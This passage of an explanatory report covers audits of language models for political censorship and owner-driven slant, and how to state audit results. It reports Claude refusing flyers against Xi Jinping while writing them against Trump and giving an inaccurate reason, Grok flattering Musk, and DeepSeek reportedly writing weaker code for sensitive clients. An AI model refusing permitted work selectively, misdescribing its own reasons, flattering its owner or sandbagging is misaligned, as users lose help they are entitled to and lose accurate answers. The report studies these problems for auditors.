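DeepSeek's gaps are about as large as those of Llama and Gemini 3 Pro, and smaller than Claude's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made all five requested flyers against Donald Trump but refused all five against Xi Jinping, claiming in one refusal that it doesn't make such flyers about any political leader.

Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that Anthropic's own test scored Claude at 94% for political even-handedness. The two results don't have to conflict, because a model can present both sides of a debate fairly and still refuse to help one country's protesters more often than another's.

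The Oversight Board can't tell what caused the gaps. Some refusals mentioned local laws against insulting a king and others mentioned danger to the user, but a model's explanation of its own behavior is unreliable. A refusal meant to protect a protester is more sympathetic than one meant to obey a censor, but both leave the user without a flyer. Ten places are also too few to separate the effect of speech laws from other differences between countries. For example, Taiwan has strong speech protections but had the fifth-highest refusal rate.

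The published figures for Taiwan probably contain a mistake. They show Gemini 3 Flash refusing 25% of the requests, although the report states elsewhere that this model never refused any. The rates for the two Gemini, two DeepSeek and two GPT models seem to be next to the wrong names. Putting the names in alphabetical order makes the averages match the rates in the table above. DeepSeek-V3.2 would then have refused 25% of requests about Taiwan, compared with about 3% of requests about the other four free places. That fits Beijing's sensitivities better than a high refusal rate for Gemini would.

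All the prompts were in English, and the researchers turned off the cloud providers' extra filters. The results don't show how these models behave in Chinese or Thai. They also don't cover translation, summarization or coding, though writing a flyer is closer to those tasks than giving an opinion is.

### DeepSeek and Grok

Owners, as well as states, can impose a slant on a model. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, compares DeepSeek's weaker code for politically sensitive clients with the flattery of Elon Musk by Grok, a model from his company xAI. Grok's answers had repeatedly described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. Uren argues that imposing an ideology on a model has unexpected results, and that Grok's flattery casts doubt on its answers wherever Musk has an interest.

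This is a good reason to test Grok, but it doesn't measure how Grok behaves. Uren gives examples but no rates, and suspects that CrowdStrike picked the worst of its DeepSeek results. In the Oversight Board's test, Grok 4 Fast never refused to write critical material about any of the ten places, but that doesn't show how it handles criticism of the company's owner. An auditor could have Grok summarize matched articles about accidents at Tesla, Musk's car company, and at a rival. To test coding, the auditor could request the same code for a group that campaigns against Musk and for one that campaigns against another billionaire.

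Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a way to look for both kinds of slant. They put the same questions to eight models or services, turned each answer into an embedding, and measured the average distance between one model's answers and the others'. They also had a judge model score the answers for evasion and slant, and compared each score with the median for the other models.

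DeepSeek-R1, run on DeepSeek's own service, stood out on 100 questions about China but not on 100 about American politics. Meta's chatbot stood out on 50 questions about Meta, while the downloadable Llama 4 model did not. The method therefore also detected an American company's chatbot answering unusually about the company, possibly to protect it.

The Amazon-hosted copy of R1 didn't stand out on China, which is hard to reconcile with Naseh and colleagues' finding of heavy censorship in the downloadable R1. Different questions may explain the discrepancy. The method also can't detect a slant that most of the models share. The comparison models were mostly Western, so a common Western view of American politics would become the baseline.

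### Is it partisan to audit a rival's models?

The objection that these audits are politics presented as measurement has some merit. If auditors test only subjects that embarrass China, they will find only Chinese censorship. The White House told CAISI to evaluate advanced models from China, and its DeepSeek results came out with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". CAISI scored agreement with the Communist Party's talking points, but its announcements include no similar score for Washington's. OMB's list of possible disclosures includes changes made for other governments but not for the US federal government.

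The best reply is to run the same tests on every developer's models, and researchers who have done so found that the amount of censorship varies. In Liu and colleagues' test of matched requests for political help, American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, but the gap was much larger for Chinese models. Among the non-Chinese models in Frank's study, only Amazon's Nova had a large gap, 38 points, between questions sensitive in China and their controls. Noels and colleagues found that several providers' models refused most often about figures from their own country. These results don't support the view that only Chinese models have a problem or that all models are equally bad.

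A partisan motive biases the choice of tests more than their results. Nobody seems to have checked whether American models drop facts when they summarize reports about American prisons or drone strikes, so there is no basis for assuming that they don't. A fairer design would test every model on a separate list of sensitive subjects for each of several states, with matched controls. This would distinguish a model that drops facts only about its home country from one that drops facts about every government, and both from a model that is just weak.

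### How to word the result

The claim "No censorship found" is nearly useless on its own, because it could describe 2,000 translations checked by bilingual readers or ten questions typed into a chatbot. A useful claim includes enough detail for someone else to repeat the audit and know what it could have missed. The details below are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | ExampleLM-9B, exact weights file named, 8-bit copy, run locally with no system prompt |
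| Task | Translating news reports; no summaries or code |
| Languages | English into simplified Chinese |
| Topics | Protests, detentions and labor disputes in China |
| Controls | The same reports set in Peru, 400 pairs |
| Comparison models | Three named versions from three countries, each compared separately |
| Measure | Share of translations that lose who carried out an action |
| Smallest detectable effect | 8.4 points |
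| Result | Largest difference in differences: 2 points (95% interval: −4 to 8) |
| Plain omission rates | About 10% for every model and both kinds of report |
| Date | Tests finished on 20 November 2026 |

CAISI's description of its GLM-5.2 setup is a good example for the first row. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the 8-bit version because the developer seemed to serve that one, and listed its settings. It then reproduced some of the developer's scores to rule out a setup mistake.

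The smallest detectable effect is the smallest real gap that the audit had a good chance of finding, usually 80%. With omission rates near 10% and 400 independent pairs, the standard error of the difference in differences is about √(4 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400), or 3 points. Multiplying by 2.8, the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 used earlier, gives a smallest detectable effect of 8.4 points. With only 20 pairs, it would be about 38 points. An audit that small would miss a real gap of 20 points about two times in three, and its author could then truthfully report finding no censorship.

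A near-zero result needs the same care. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares how DeepSeek and Western models, including Grok, rated the acceptability of actions in moral scenarios. In English, DeepSeek gave the stricter rating more often than the Western models did, by 4.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 9.0. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, was 1.1, so the data hardly favored either. This result doesn't justify reporting either "no difference" or "DeepSeek is stricter".

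For the invented audit, a fair one-sentence claim is: "In November 2026, we tested this copy of ExampleLM-9B on translating news from English into Chinese and found no clear sign that it obscures who carried out an action more often in news about China than in matched news about Peru, but we could have missed a gap of less than about 8 points." If a marketing department shortens this, the version, task, languages and date should stay, because a buyer who plans to summarize Chinese articles in English needs to see that nobody has tested the model for that.
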